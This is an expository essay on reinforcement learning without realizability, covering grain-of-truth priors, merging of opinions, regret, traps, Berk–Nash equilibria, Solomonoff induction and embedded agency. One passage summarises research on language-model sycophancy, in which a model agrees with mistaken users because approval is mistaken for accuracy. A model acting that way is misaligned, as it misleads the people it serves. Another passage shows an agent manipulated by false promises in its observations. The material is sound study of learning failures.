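# Learning without realizability and what it means for decision theory, multi-agent prediction and self-modification

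## What does it mean for a learner to have the truth among its hypotheses?

In the mathematical theory of learning, a learner starts with a collection of hypotheses about how the world works and shifts its confidence towards those that fit its observations. Realizability is the assumption that one of these hypotheses is exactly right. Most of the guarantees that theorists have proved for learning agents rest on this assumption, including the guarantees that a learner's predictions become accurate and that its decisions end up nearly as good as those of someone who knew the truth from the start.

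Some agents can hardly have the truth among their hypotheses. An agent may be part of the world it is learning about, deal with people or programs that predict its behaviour, learn about others who are learning about it, or rewrite its own code. A full description of such a world has to include something at least as complicated as the agent. Several problems in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose, have this structure. Some researchers require the learner only to match the best of a fixed set of options in hindsight. Others use hypotheses that leave parts of the world undescribed, or enlarge the set of hypotheses until it includes agents like the learner. All these approaches start from the standard theory, and it is hard to judge what they gain without knowing exactly what that theory guarantees and under what conditions.

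### Agents, environments and losses

The usual setting is reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn to act by trial and error. At each discrete time step t, the agent takes an action aₜ from a finite set and then receives an observation oₜ from another finite set. A history h is the sequence of actions and observations so far, written a₀o₀a₁o₁ and so on. Gelb (2025), in *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, gives the example of a bird in front of three levers. The bird's actions are choosing one of the levers, and its observations are "seeds" and "no seeds".

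A policy π gives the probability π(a | h) that the agent takes action a after each history h. An environment μ gives the probability μ(o | h, a) of the next observation o after each history h and action a. In the bird's environment, lever 1 yields seeds with probability 0.9, lever 2 with probability 0.5 and lever 3 with probability 0.3, whatever happened before. The definition also allows these probabilities to depend on the history. For example, a lever might yield seeds reliably only if the bird did not press it last time. But an environment depends on the agent only through the actions it has actually taken, not through its policy, which also includes what the agent would have done in other circumstances.

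A policy and an environment together determine the probability of every history. At each step, the policy's probability for the action is multiplied by the environment's probability for the observation, and the product over all steps is the probability of the history. Suppose a bird tosses a coin to choose between levers 1 and 2, and lever 1 gives no seeds with probability 0.1. The probability that its first step is "lever 1, no seeds" is then 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

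Each step also brings a loss ℓₜ between 0 and 1. For the bird, seeds cost 0 and no seeds cost 1. (Much of the literature maximises rewards instead, and a loss is then one minus the reward.) An agent that lives indefinitely would pile up infinite loss under almost any policy, so the theory weights later losses less, using a discount γ between 0 and 1:

L = (1 − γ)(ℓ₀ + γℓ₁ + γ²ℓ₂ + …)

The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to one, so the total loss stays between 0 and 1. A γ close to 1 describes a patient agent. At γ = 0.99, the first hundred steps carry about 63 per cent of the weight. L(π, μ, γ) is the expected total loss of policy π in environment μ. A bird that always presses lever 1 has an expected loss of 0.1, and one that always presses lever 3 has 0.7. A policy is optimal in an environment if it minimises this expected loss. With finitely many actions and observations, every environment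 has at least one optimal policy that does not randomise.

The loss here depends only on what the agent has done and seen. One reader of Gelb's post objected that this restriction probably excludes most humans, who still care about their children when blindfolded. The objection seems right, but all the theorems below use the restriction.

### Hypotheses and the grain of truth

The agent does not know the true environment μ. It has a hypothesis class M, a finite or countably infinite set of environments, and a prior w, which assigns each environment ν in M a weight w(ν), with the weights adding up to one. The weighted average of all the environments in M, the Bayesian mixture ξ, is itself an environment. After a history h, Bayes' rule gives the new weights, the posterior:

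w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(h) / ξ(h)

Here ν(h) is the probability of the observations in h under ν, given the actions in h, and ξ(h) is the weighted average of these probabilities over the class. A hypothesis gains weight when it gave the observations a higher probability than the average did. A Bayes-optimal policy minimises L(π, ξ, γ), the expected loss in the mixture. This expected loss includes the effect of what the agent will learn later, so an agent following the policy will sometimes accept a loss now to gain information.

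Realizability is the condition that μ is in M. The prior has a grain of truth if, in addition, w(μ) is greater than zero, however small. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, uses a slightly more general definition: the probability of any history under the mixture must be at least some fixed positive fraction of its probability under the true environment. A positive prior weight on the truth delivers this at once, with w(μ) as the fraction. (In game theory the truth in question is the strategies of the other players, which makes the condition much harder to satisfy.)

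Suppose a learner considers three possible values for a coin's probability of heads, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and gives each a prior weight of one third. The true value is 3/4, and the first four flips contain three heads. The probability of that exact sequence is 3/256 if the coin's probability of heads is 1/4, 16/256 if it is 1/2, and 27/256 if it is 3/4. The prior weights are equal and cancel, so the posterior weights are 3/46, 16/46 and 27/46. The table continues the calculation for longer runs in which three quarters of the flips come up heads.

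| Flips | Heads | Weight on 1/4 | Weight on 1/2 | Weight on 3/4 (true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.065 | 0.348 | 0.587 |
| 20 | 15 | 0.00002 | 0.068 | 0.932 |
| 40 | 30 | under 0.000001 | 0.005 | 0.995 |

Even a small grain of truth can be enough for the learner to find the truth. If the fair coin has a prior weight of 0.998 and the two others have 0.001 each, the odds of the true bias against the fair coin grow by a factor of about 1.14 per flip on a typical run, so they reach even after around 53 flips. After 100 flips with 75 heads, they are about 480 to one in favour of the true bias. But a prior weight of exactly zero stays at zero however many flips the learner sees, because Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior.

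In a world without randomness, the prior weight w(μ) on the true environment μ limits how many mistakes the learner can make. Suppose the learner always guesses the observation it considers most likely. Whenever the guess is wrong, the mixture gave the actual observation a probability of at most one half, so the mixture's probability for the whole record falls by at least half. But that probability can never drop below w(μ), since the true environment gives the record probability one. As Leike points out, the learner therefore makes at most log₂(1/w(μ)) mistakes in total. With a prior weight of one in a thousand on the truth, it makes at most nine.

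### What merging secures, and what it leaves open

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the general result behind the coin example in 1962. Let P be the true probability distribution over infinite sequences of observations and Q the learner's. Suppose that every event with probability zero under Q also has probability zero under P, a condition that mathematicians call absolute continuity. Then, with P-probability one,

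sup |Q(A | x₁…xₙ) − P(A | x₁…xₙ)| → 0 as n → ∞,

where the supremum runs over all events A. In words, the learner's forecasts and the true probabilities become uniformly close, for the next observation and also for statements about the whole infinite future. A grain of truth is enough to satisfy the condition, because Q(A) is then at least w(P) times P(A), and cannot be zero unless P(A) is.

The proof in QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions* also explains why the theorem holds. It tracks the ratio Zₙ = P(x₁…xₙ)/Q(x₁…xₙ) as the data come in. Under the learner's beliefs this ratio is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value is its present value, and a non-negative martingale converges to a limit. If the data come from P, the limit is positive. The distance between the two forecasts after n observations equals half the amount by which the learner still expects Z to move, divided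 by Zₙ, so the distance goes to zero as the ratio settles. In the coin example, Zₙ is the posterior weight on the truth divided by its prior weight. It rises from 1 to 1.76, 2.80 and 2.98 down the rows of the table, and its limit is 3.

Without this condition, two people's opinions may never merge, even if they see the same evidence. *Understanding the merging of opinions with increasing information* (Malyasova, 2022) gives the simplest example. Ann is certain that a coin lands heads with probability 2/3, and Bob is certain that it is fair. They can watch the same flips forever and neither will change their mind. By the law of large numbers, Ann gives probability zero to a long-run frequency of one half, while Bob gives it probability one.

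A grain of truth is sufficient for good forecasts, though it is not always necessary. QuantEcon's lecture simulates a coin with bias 0.65 and two observers who spread their priors continuously over all possible biases. The sceptic starts out expecting heads with probability 1/9, and the optimist with probability 8/9. A continuous prior gives no single bias positive probability, so the Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not apply to this coin. Yet after 600 flips both observers' probabilities of heads on the next flip are within about two percentage points of 0.65, and the distance between their forecasts of the entire future, on a scale from 0 to 1, has dropped from 0.99 to 0.23. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem explains this, but it relies on the coin having some fixed bias, which is still an assumption about what the world is like. According to Leike, a learner of this general sort gets the probabilities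 of the next few flips right in the long run whatever the bias, but no single learner can get the probabilities of all events in the infinite future right for every bias.

The theorem has a more serious limit for an agent that acts, because the data then depend on the agent's policy and merging concerns only the histories that policy produces. Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) notes that the agent may still hold false beliefs about what would have happened under another policy. Leike makes the same point about values, where the agent learns to estimate its own policy's loss correctly but the policy may still be bad.

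Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers. The familiar lever gives a loss of 0.5 every time. The untried lever gives either a loss of 0 every time or a loss of 1 every time, and the agent assigns probability 0.4 to the first case. An impatient agent compares 0.5 with the untried lever's expected loss of 0.6 and keeps pulling the familiar one. If the untried lever is in fact the good one, the truth is in the hypothesis class with a substantial prior weight of 0.4, and the agent's forecasts about its own future are perfect from the first step. But it still loses 0.5 at every step forever, and its belief about the untried lever stays at 0.4 because it never sees any evidence about that lever.

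This particular agent will explore if it is patient enough. If it tries the unknown lever once and returns to the known one in the bad case, its expected total loss is 0.6(1 − γ) + 0.3γ, or 0.6 − 0.3γ. This is below 0.5 when γ exceeds 1/3, so a Bayes-optimal agent with any reasonable concern for its future will try the unknown lever. The theory's notion of successful learning builds on this effect of patience.

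### Regret and learnable classes

The regret of a policy in an environment is the loss it incurs beyond that of the best policy for that environment:

Reg(π, μ, γ) = L(π, μ, γ) − min L(π′, μ, γ),

with the minimum over all policies π′. A bird that sits on lever 3 has a regret of 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. Finding things out takes time, so one cannot ask for zero regret in every environment of a class. What one can ask is that the cost of finding out becomes negligible for a very patient agent. A class M is learnable if there is a family of policies, one policy for each γ, whose regret tends to zero in every environment in M as γ tends to 1. The family may depend on the class, but it has to be the same family for all the environments in it, because the agent does not know which one it is in.

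*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (Matolcsi, 2023) goes through the standard examples. Environments like the bird's, in which the observation depends only on the current action, are called bandits, after slot machines. Any class of bandits is learnable by an agent that usually takes the action with the best record so far and tries the others less and less often. Worlds with finitely many hidden states, a much wider class, are also learnable if the agent can always find its way from any state to any other. As a rule of thumb, a class is learnable if no short run of mistakes loses the agent too much reward in any of its members.

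In a learnable class the Bayesian agent needs no special exploration scheme. If M is countable and learnable, and the prior gives positive weight to every environment in it (a non-dogmatic prior), then the Bayes-optimal policies learn M. Gelb's *Proof section to an introduction to reinforcement learning* (2025) derives this by contradiction, and the same ingredients give a short direct argument. Define the Bayesian regret of a policy as its average regret under the prior:

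BReg(π, w, γ) = Σ w(μ) · Reg(π, μ, γ)

The loss of the best policy in each environment does not depend on π, so the policy with the least expected loss in the mixture also has the least Bayesian regret. If a family of policies learns the class, its regret tends to zero in each environment. Its average regret then tends to zero too, because no regret exceeds one and the weights add up to one. (With infinitely many environments, this step needs the dominated convergence theorem.) The Bayes-optimal policy does at least as well on average, so its Bayesian regret, BReg, also tends to zero. Its regret in any single environment μ is at most BReg/w(μ), because BReg is a sum of non-negative terms that includes w(μ) times the regret in μ. Since w(μ) is fixed and positive, the regret in μ tends to zero as well.

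The last step uses the grain of truth, and the bound it gives depends on the environment's prior weight. An average regret of 0.00001 guarantees a regret of at most 0.01 in an environment with prior weight 1/1000, but guarantees nothing in one with weight 1/1,000,000. The theorem describes only the limit, and gives no single rate of convergence that holds for every environment in an infinite class. It also doesn't help anyone find the policy. Matolcsi remarks that computing a Bayes-optimal policy is usually intractable, and that practical algorithms aim for low regret by other means.

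### Traps

That theorem assumes learnability, which realizability does not guarantee. The standard counterexample comes from Marcus Hutter's work on universal artificial intelligence. The agent has two actions, left and right, and two observations, heaven (loss 0) and hell (loss 1). In the first environment, going left at the first step leads to heaven forever and going right leads to hell forever. In the second environment, the outcomes are reversed.

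If the hypothesis class contains both environments, it is certain to contain the true one. A policy that goes left at first with probability p has a regret of 1 − p in the first environment and p in the second. These sum to 1, so the regret is at least 1/2 in one of the environments, whatever the value of γ. Making the agent more patient therefore doesn't help, and the class is not learnable. With prior weights of 0.4 on the first environment and 0.6 on the second, the Bayes-optimal policy goes right. If the first environment is the true one, a single observation raises the agent's weight on it from 0.4 to 1, and the agent then predicts everything correctly but stays in hell.

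A trap is an action like this one, whose bad consequences the agent cannot undo. Traps can also stop exploration before it begins. In the two-lever example, if the first pull of the untried lever is irrevocable and leads to a loss of either 0 forever or 1 forever, the expected loss of trying it is 0.6 at every γ, against 0.5 for the familiar lever. Even the most patient Bayesian agent therefore never pulls it. This is the right decision given the agent's prior, but if the untried lever was the good one, the agent never finds out and its regret is 0.5.

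Traps and non-realizability are therefore separate difficulties. In the heaven-or-hell class, learning fails even though the class contains the true environment. A class of bandits has no traps and learning succeeds in every member, but the theorem on Bayes-optimal policies does not apply if the true environment is not a bandit. Theorists mostly handle traps by excluding them. Leike, for example, assumes that the agent can recover from its mistakes, and proves that average regret per step then vanishes for Thompson sampling. In this method, the agent repeatedly draws an environment from its posterior and acts for a while as if it were the true one. Matolcsi calls how to act in a world with traps a big open problem, and observes that the real world is full of them, death being the most notable.

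### Why not put everything in the class?

The no-free-lunch theorems show that a learner cannot avoid missing the truth by making its hypothesis class so large that nothing is left out. The idea behind them already appears in the prediction of bits. Given any learner, we can build a sequence by always choosing as the next bit the one to which the learner gives the lower probability (or either one, in a tie). The learner does no better than chance at any point on this sequence, while someone who knew the rule would never make a mistake. Leike uses this construction, which goes back to Shane Legg, to show that no learner can predict everything. Treating all sequences as equally likely does not help, because the probability of the next bit is then one half whatever came before, and the learner learns nothing. Nor can a prior give every sequence positive probability. There are uncountably many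 infinite sequences, and, as Malyasova explains, at most countably many of them can have positive probability, because at most n can have a probability above 1/n. A learner must therefore exclude some possibilities from the start if it is to learn anything. The broadest class in common use contains every environment that a computer program can simulate, and no program can compute the Bayesian mixture over that class.

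## What goes wrong when the truth is missing?

A learner whose hypothesis class leaves out the true environment still applies Bayes' rule and usually still becomes confident in some hypothesis. An agent that is part of its own world is always in this position. Sometimes the hypothesis it settles on works almost as well as the truth would. In other cases it never settles on one, or it settles on one that keeps hurting its performance, and more evidence doesn't help.

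### Two sequences that no coin produces

Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* compares two simple cases. A learner assumes it is watching flips of a coin with a fixed but unknown bias, and initially considers all biases equally likely. After h heads in n flips, its probability of heads on the next flip is (h + 1)/(n + 2), a formula known as Laplace's rule of succession.

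Suppose first that heads and tails strictly alternate, beginning with heads. The learner's probability of heads is 2/3 after one flip, then 1/2, then 3/5, then 1/2 again. After 99 flips it is 51/101, and it converges to 1/2. No coin in the class alternates, but the fair coin has the right long-run frequency, and Gelb counts it as a reasonable approximation.

The second sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on, with each run twice as long as the last.

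| Run just ended | Flips so far | Heads so far | Probability of heads | Next run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head | 1 | 1 | 2/3 = 0.667 | 2 tails |
| 2 tails | 3 | 1 | 2/5 = 0.400 | 4 heads |
| 4 heads | 7 | 5 | 6/9 = 0.667 | 8 tails |
| 8 tails | 15 | 5 | 6/17 = 0.353 | 16 heads |
| 16 heads | 31 | 21 | 22/33 = 0.667 | 32 tails |
| 32 tails | 63 | 21 | 22/65 = 0.338 | 64 heads |

The probability swings between 2/3 and about 1/3 forever. It is most wrong at the start of each new run. In the run of 32 tails, the learner keeps favouring heads for the first 11 flips, and in each later run the correction takes about twice as long as in the run before.

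How much harm this does depends on what the learner uses its forecasts for. Suppose it has to call each flip and always names the likelier outcome. On the alternating sequence, heads is one ahead after every odd-numbered flip, so the learner calls heads and is wrong every time. After even-numbered flips the counts are level and it can only guess. On the doubling runs it is wrong about a third of the time, so the alternating sequence, supposedly the harmless case, is worse for this purpose. The fair coin is useless for calling its flips one by one, even though it is an excellent approximation for predicting how many heads the next thousand flips will bring.

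### The closest hypothesis and the worse action

Statisticians have a general description of what a misspecified learner comes to believe when the observations are independent draws from one distribution P. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that the posterior then ends up on a particular set of hypotheses, which may have more than one member. These are the hypotheses closest to P in Kullback–Leibler divergence:

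D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

where the sum runs over the possible observations x. The divergence is zero if Q equals P and positive otherwise. It appears here because of the way Bayes' rule works. Each observation x multiplies the odds of hypothesis Q₁ against Q₂ by Q₁(x)/Q₂(x). By the law of large numbers, the logarithm of the odds therefore grows by D(P‖Q₂) − D(P‖Q₁) per observation on average, and the hypothesis with the smaller divergence wins. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved the same for much larger classes and gave conditions that determine the speed.

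The theorem doesn't guarantee that the posterior converges. Suppose the class contains only coins with biases 1/4 and 3/4, and the true coin is fair, so both hypotheses are equally far from the truth. Each head multiplies the odds of 3/4 against 1/4 by three, and each tail divides them by three. Starting from even odds, five more heads than tails puts the odds at 243 to 1. A fair coin will repeatedly go from five more heads than tails to five more tails than heads and back, so the learner will keep switching from near certainty in one false hypothesis to near certainty in the other. Berk had already pointed out that the posterior need not converge in any sense.

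Even when a single closest hypothesis exists, it can be the wrong one to act on. For example, a shopkeeper beside a river decides every morning whether to put out sandbags. Sandbags cost 0.05 a day. A flood costs 1 without sandbags and nothing extra with them. Every evening the shopkeeper notes whether the day was dry, wet or flooded. The shopkeeper has two hypotheses, A and B, with equal prior weights.

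| | Dry | Wet | Flooded | Divergence from truth | Expected loss without sandbags | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | sandbags |
| A | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.084 | 0.02 | no sandbags |
| B | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.320 | 0.10 | sandbags |

Hypothesis A is almost right about ordinary weather but gives floods a fifth of their true probability, while hypothesis B is exactly right about floods but badly wrong about ordinary weather. Each flood multiplies the odds in favour of B by five, but each wet day multiplies the odds in favour of A by 4.3, and wet days are four times as common as floods. After 20 typical days the odds are about 110 to 1 in favour of A, and after 50 they are above 100,000 to 1. The shopkeeper therefore leaves the sandbags indoors for good and loses 0.10 a day instead of 0.05.

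The trouble is that the divergence counts every error in the probabilities, including errors about drizzle that don't affect the shop. Someone who ignored the weather model and compared the average cost of the two choices would soon notice the mistake.

### When the agent's choices select its data

The shopkeeper at least sees the same weather whatever they do. Most agents see only the consequences of their own actions, so their actions affect which hypothesis fits best, and that hypothesis affects what they do next. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) describes the states in which this loop can stabilize.

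Suppose a single agent takes action x with probability σ(x). Let Q(·|x) be the true distribution of the consequences of x, and Q_θ(·|x) their distribution under hypothesis θ. The misfit of θ is then an average of divergences, weighted by how often the agent takes each action:

K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(x) · D(Q(·|x)‖Q_θ(·|x)).

The strategy σ is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if it is optimal under some belief that puts all its weight on hypotheses with the smallest K(σ, θ). With several players, each player's strategy must meet this condition. If the class contains the truth and the data identify one distribution for every action, the definition reduces to ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which each player does best given what the others do.

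One of their examples, which goes back to a story by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, concerns an instructor who sees a student's first performance s and praises or criticises it before the student performs again. The two performances are in fact independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so the feedback has no effect. The instructor wants a good second performance, but incurs a penalty of κ|s| for criticising an above-average performance or praising a below-average one. The best policy is therefore honest feedback. But the instructor's hypotheses all take the form "second performance = first performance + effect of the feedback + noise", which leaves out regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

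When κ = 1.81, the instructor in equilibrium criticises every performance up to one standard deviation above average, about 84 per cent of them. On average, the criticised students start below the mean and improve by 0.29, while the praised students start far above it and drop by 1.53. The instructor concludes that criticism helps and praise harms, and the difference of about 1.81 is just large enough to justify the dishonest criticism. The instructor's average loss per student is 0.28 higher than it would be with honest feedback.

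The agent that kept pulling the familiar lever lacked data about the other one, but the instructor has plenty of experience with both praise and criticism, and every new student confirms the averages. The missing hypothesis and the policy together produce the false belief. An instructor who chose between praise and criticism by coin toss would correctly find that neither has any effect on average. But an instructor who believed this would go back to honest feedback, criticising weak performances and praising strong ones, which would bring back the false belief.

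In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, no fixed action is stable. A monopolist can charge 2, which sells 34 units on average for a revenue of 68, or 10, which sells 2 units for a revenue of 20. The monopolist believes that demand is a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The line through the true averages has a = 42 and b = 4, which are outside these ranges. A monopolist who always charges 2 fits the sales perfectly with a = 40 and b = 3, and then expects to sell 10 units at the high price, for a revenue of 100. After switching to 10, the monopolist sees poor sales and concludes that the low price is better. The only equilibrium is to charge 2 with probability 35/36 and 10 with probability 1/36. The supporting belief is a = 40 and b = 10/3, under which both prices seem to bring in 66.7. This belief greatly overestimates revenue at the high price, but the monopolist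 charges that price so rarely that the error hardly affects the fit. Charging 10 brings in 48 less than charging 2, but at this frequency the expected loss is only about 1.3 per sale period.

Some agents with misspecified models still act optimally. Esponda and Pouzo consider a worker under a progressive income tax who doesn't realise that the marginal rate rises with income. If the worker assumes the marginal rate equals the average rate, they underestimate the tax on an extra hour's pay and work too much. If they instead fit a straight line to their tax bills, and shocks to income are normally distributed, the line's slope matches the true expected marginal rate at the income they earn. They then choose the optimal effort, even though their model of the tax schedule is wrong at other incomes.

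Esponda and Pouzo prove that every game in their framework, with finitely many actions and consequences, has at least one such equilibrium. They also show that if the behaviour of Bayesian agents settles down, it settles on one of these equilibria. The proof assumes that agents care only about the current period, and adds small random disturbances to their payoffs. But Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) point out in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* that behaviour may never settle.

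In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to language models. In their account, a model that learns from human feedback cannot distinguish approval from accuracy, so agreeing with a mistaken user generates data that seem to justify agreeing. This sycophancy is either stable or part of a cycle, depending on the rewards. They tested six families of models and report that the behaviour changed across reward settings as the theory predicts. This gives the theory some support, though other explanations could also fit the results. The theory also assumes that a language model has a set of possible world models that further learning cannot enlarge.

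### Good performance inside the class, failure outside it

An agent that does well in every environment of a broad class may still do badly outside it. Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives a simple example. The agent has a good action, which always gives a loss of 0, and a bad action, which always gives a loss of 1. It also sees a stream of bits unrelated to its losses. Its hypothesis class consists of bandits. One possible policy is to play the bad action as long as the bits read 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and to switch permanently to the good action at the first deviation.

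The policy is absurd, but its regret is tiny in every bandit. If the bits are fair coin flips, the chance that the pattern still holds halves at every step, so the expected number of bad actions is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which is 2. In the least favourable bandit it is about 2.2. The regret is therefore at most 2.2(1 − γ), or 0.022 at γ = 0.99, and it goes to zero as γ approaches 1. This policy therefore learns the class by the usual definition. But in an environment that alternates between 0 and 1, it plays the bad action forever and suffers the largest possible loss. Adding a little noise to the environment need not prevent this, because a similar policy can tolerate some deviations from the pattern and still have low regret on every bandit.

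A policy that learns a broader class of worlds can still fail, but on other regular sequences. Worlds with finitely many hidden states include one that alternates, so a policy that learns this class can't fail on alternation. It can still fail on a sequence that marks the square-free numbers (those not divisible by any square above 1, such as 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 10), because every world in the class makes a long stretch of that sequence extremely unlikely. This matters because the sequence is regular, and a real environment could easily produce it. Failures only on random-looking strings would matter little, since no environment is likely to produce any particular one.

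Matolcsi admits that the example feels contrived, and it is hard to see why any training process would produce this policy. But it shows that low regret on a class guarantees nothing outside it. Bayes-optimality is a stronger requirement. Suppose that the agent's actions don't influence its observations, that all its hypotheses agree on this, and that at least one hypothesis gives every finite sequence nonzero probability. Then a Bayes-optimal agent never takes an action if another would be better whatever the observation, because switching to the better action would lower its expected loss.

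This protection disappears once some hypotheses allow the agent's actions to affect what it sees. In Matolcsi's second construction, the observations spell out a message in Morse code saying that the agent's actions haven't mattered so far, but that if it plays the costly action until a certain step, a long run of pleasant observations will follow. The agent complies, but the pleasant observations don't follow. The observations then spell out an apology and a bigger promise for a later step.

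Whether the agent falls for this again depends on its prior. Suppose that for every step n, it has a hypothesis that messages appear until step n and the promise made for step n is kept, while all its other hypotheses make such messages very unlikely. When a promise fails, the failure refutes the hypothesis for that step, but the hypothesis for the next step has predicted everything correctly so far, and the agent now assigns it most of the probability.

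A simplified calculation gives an idea of the damage. Suppose that complying adds 0.1 to the agent's loss per step and that the promised observations would reduce it by 0.25 per step. The first message asks for 100 steps of compliance in return for 200 steps of those observations, and each later message doubles both numbers. If the agent gives each new promise a probability of one half, and otherwise expects its actions to make no difference, it expects the first offer to reduce its loss by 25 in return for adding 10. With γ = 0.9999, the agent keeps accepting until the period of compliance exceeds about 6,450 steps, when the reward is too distant to justify complying. By then it has complied for 12,700 steps, and its regret is about 0.07. A more patient agent does no better because it accepts longer offers, and the regret stays between about 0.05 and 0.07 as γ tends to 1.

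No hypothesis here involves a trap. The consequences are all temporary, so a patient agent could test any hypothesis without lasting harm. The class is learnable, and the agent fails only because it does not include the true environment, which gives false information every time. Infra-Bayesian agents, whose hypotheses describe only part of the world, avoid some failures of the first kind but can still fail in this second way if their prior is equally peculiar.

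### What Solomonoff induction can still learn

A more natural prior might fail less easily. Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence of bits with a mixture of everything that computer programs can generate, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Its forecasts converge to the true probabilities whenever a computable process generates the sequence, a standard guarantee that *Solomonoff induction* (2026) treats as a definition of universal prediction. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) asked what happens when only part of the sequence is computable. Suppose that every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. The pattern in the even-numbered bits is easy to see, but the true environment is outside the class that the mixture covers.

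In classification, a program might label images of handwritten characters correctly even if no computable process generates the images. If a learner had to model the images before it could learn the labels, a simple labeling rule would help it little.

Lattimore and colleagues proved that Solomonoff induction does learn such patterns. If a computable rule sometimes predicts the next bit, otherwise abstains, and is always right when it predicts, then the learner's probability for the correct bit at those positions tends to 1, whatever the other bits are. In the proof, each program that gets one of these bits wrong can serve as a description of a finite string ending at the mistake, because the rule can be used to locate the mistake. The total weight of such descriptions becomes negligible compared with the weight of all the programs that reproduce the sequence so far.

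Some programs stop or get stuck, so the raw mixture assigns some probability to there being no next bit. The theorem holds if the learner rescales the probabilities of 0 and 1 to add up to one. Lattimore and colleagues found a sequence of repeated bits on which, without this rescaling, the probability of the correct bit doesn't converge to 1, because the mixture keeps assigning too much probability to the sequence ending.

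Their proof relied on an unpublished result by other mathematicians. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) has since given a separate proof for a slightly narrower set of patterns, along with the first bounds on the speed of convergence. When a program of k bits generates the whole sequence, the learner's errors (the probabilities it gives to wrong bits) add up to at most about 0.69k. When only selected bits follow a rule, the errors on those bits still tend to zero, but their sum can be infinite, even if the bits just repeat earlier ones. Raising each error to a power just above 1 always makes the sum finite, though the bound grows exponentially with the length of the rule.

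On certain sequences whose even bits are all 0, the learner's confidence that the next even bit will be 0 keeps growing, but because the sum is infinite, the product of its confidences over all future even bits is zero. It never predicts an exception at the next step, but it gives probability 1 to one coming eventually. Such sequences are rare, because every computable distribution gives them probability zero. Bauwens and Kuznetsov also show that the difficulty comes from modelling the inputs. A variant that takes the inputs as given and assigns probabilities only to the labels again has a total error of at most about 0.69k.

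All these results concern rules without exceptions. Lattimore and colleagues left open whether the learner also finds noisy patterns, for example when each even bit is 1 with probability 0.9 and the odd bits are arbitrary. Matolcsi conjectured that it does. The question is still open for ordinary Solomonoff induction, but *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) shows that a variant with a reflective oracle does find them. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can themselves call the oracle, so the variant's hypothesis class includes programs that use the predictor's own forecasts.

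Kusum's proof uses this feature. Consider a hybrid hypothesis that follows the pattern where the pattern applies and copies the predictor's own forecasts everywhere else. The hybrid is in the class, so the predictor can't do much worse than the hybrid on any sequence. The two can differ only where the pattern applies, so the predictor must come to agree with the pattern there. The proof also covers rules that only set bounds, such as "the next bit is 1 with probability between 0.6 and 0.8". If K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the bounds, the squared distances between the forecasts and the permitted range have an expected sum of at most 0.35(K + C), where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the rule. If K + C = 100, the expected number of forecasts that miss the range by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,500, even over an infinite future. The proof doesn't work for ordinary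 Solomonoff induction, because no program can compute its forecasts, so the hybrid may fall outside the class.

A predictor of this kind, however, cannot influence the sequence and has nothing to gain by changing it. An agent that chose its actions with a Solomonoff prior could still hope for large future rewards, as in the Morse-code example. The simplicity prior should make the agent harder to deceive, since the hypothesis that the messages are true is about as simple as the hypothesis that their opposites are true. But Matolcsi is unsure whether such an agent would learn to stop taking the action that loses reward, even in environments that its actions cannot affect.

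## Why can an agent inside its world not model that world completely?

Adding the missing hypothesis would have fixed several of the failing learners described so far. The instructor, for example, needed only a hypothesis that allowed for regression to the mean. When an agent is part of the world it is learning about, the missing hypothesis would also have to describe the agent. Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* uses the term irreflexivity for an agent's inability to include among its hypotheses a complete model of itself, or of anything at least as complex. The three arguments for irreflexivity concern storage, computation and self-defeating predictions. People often conflate them, but they rest on different premises and leave different gaps.

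### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces the problem with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no clearly defined inputs and outputs, she is smaller than her world, she can think about and improve herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. The paper calls agents like Alexei dualistic and agents like Emmy embedded.

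The standard theory of learning agents describes agents like Alexei. It treats policies and environments as separate objects that interact only through actions and observations. Emmy's action, by contrast, is itself a fact about her environment. Demski and Garrabrant object that the standard theory defines rational behaviour only for an agent much bigger than its world. They would accept a theory too idealised to run on a computer if it helped them understand agents like Emmy.

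### Storing the world

Suppose an agent has 10 bits of memory and the rest of its world has another 10. The world then has 2²⁰ states, about a million, while the agent's memory has only 1,024. The agent can't have a separate memory state for every world state, so each memory state has to stand for 1,024 world states on average. Adding memory doesn't help, because the memory is itself part of the world.

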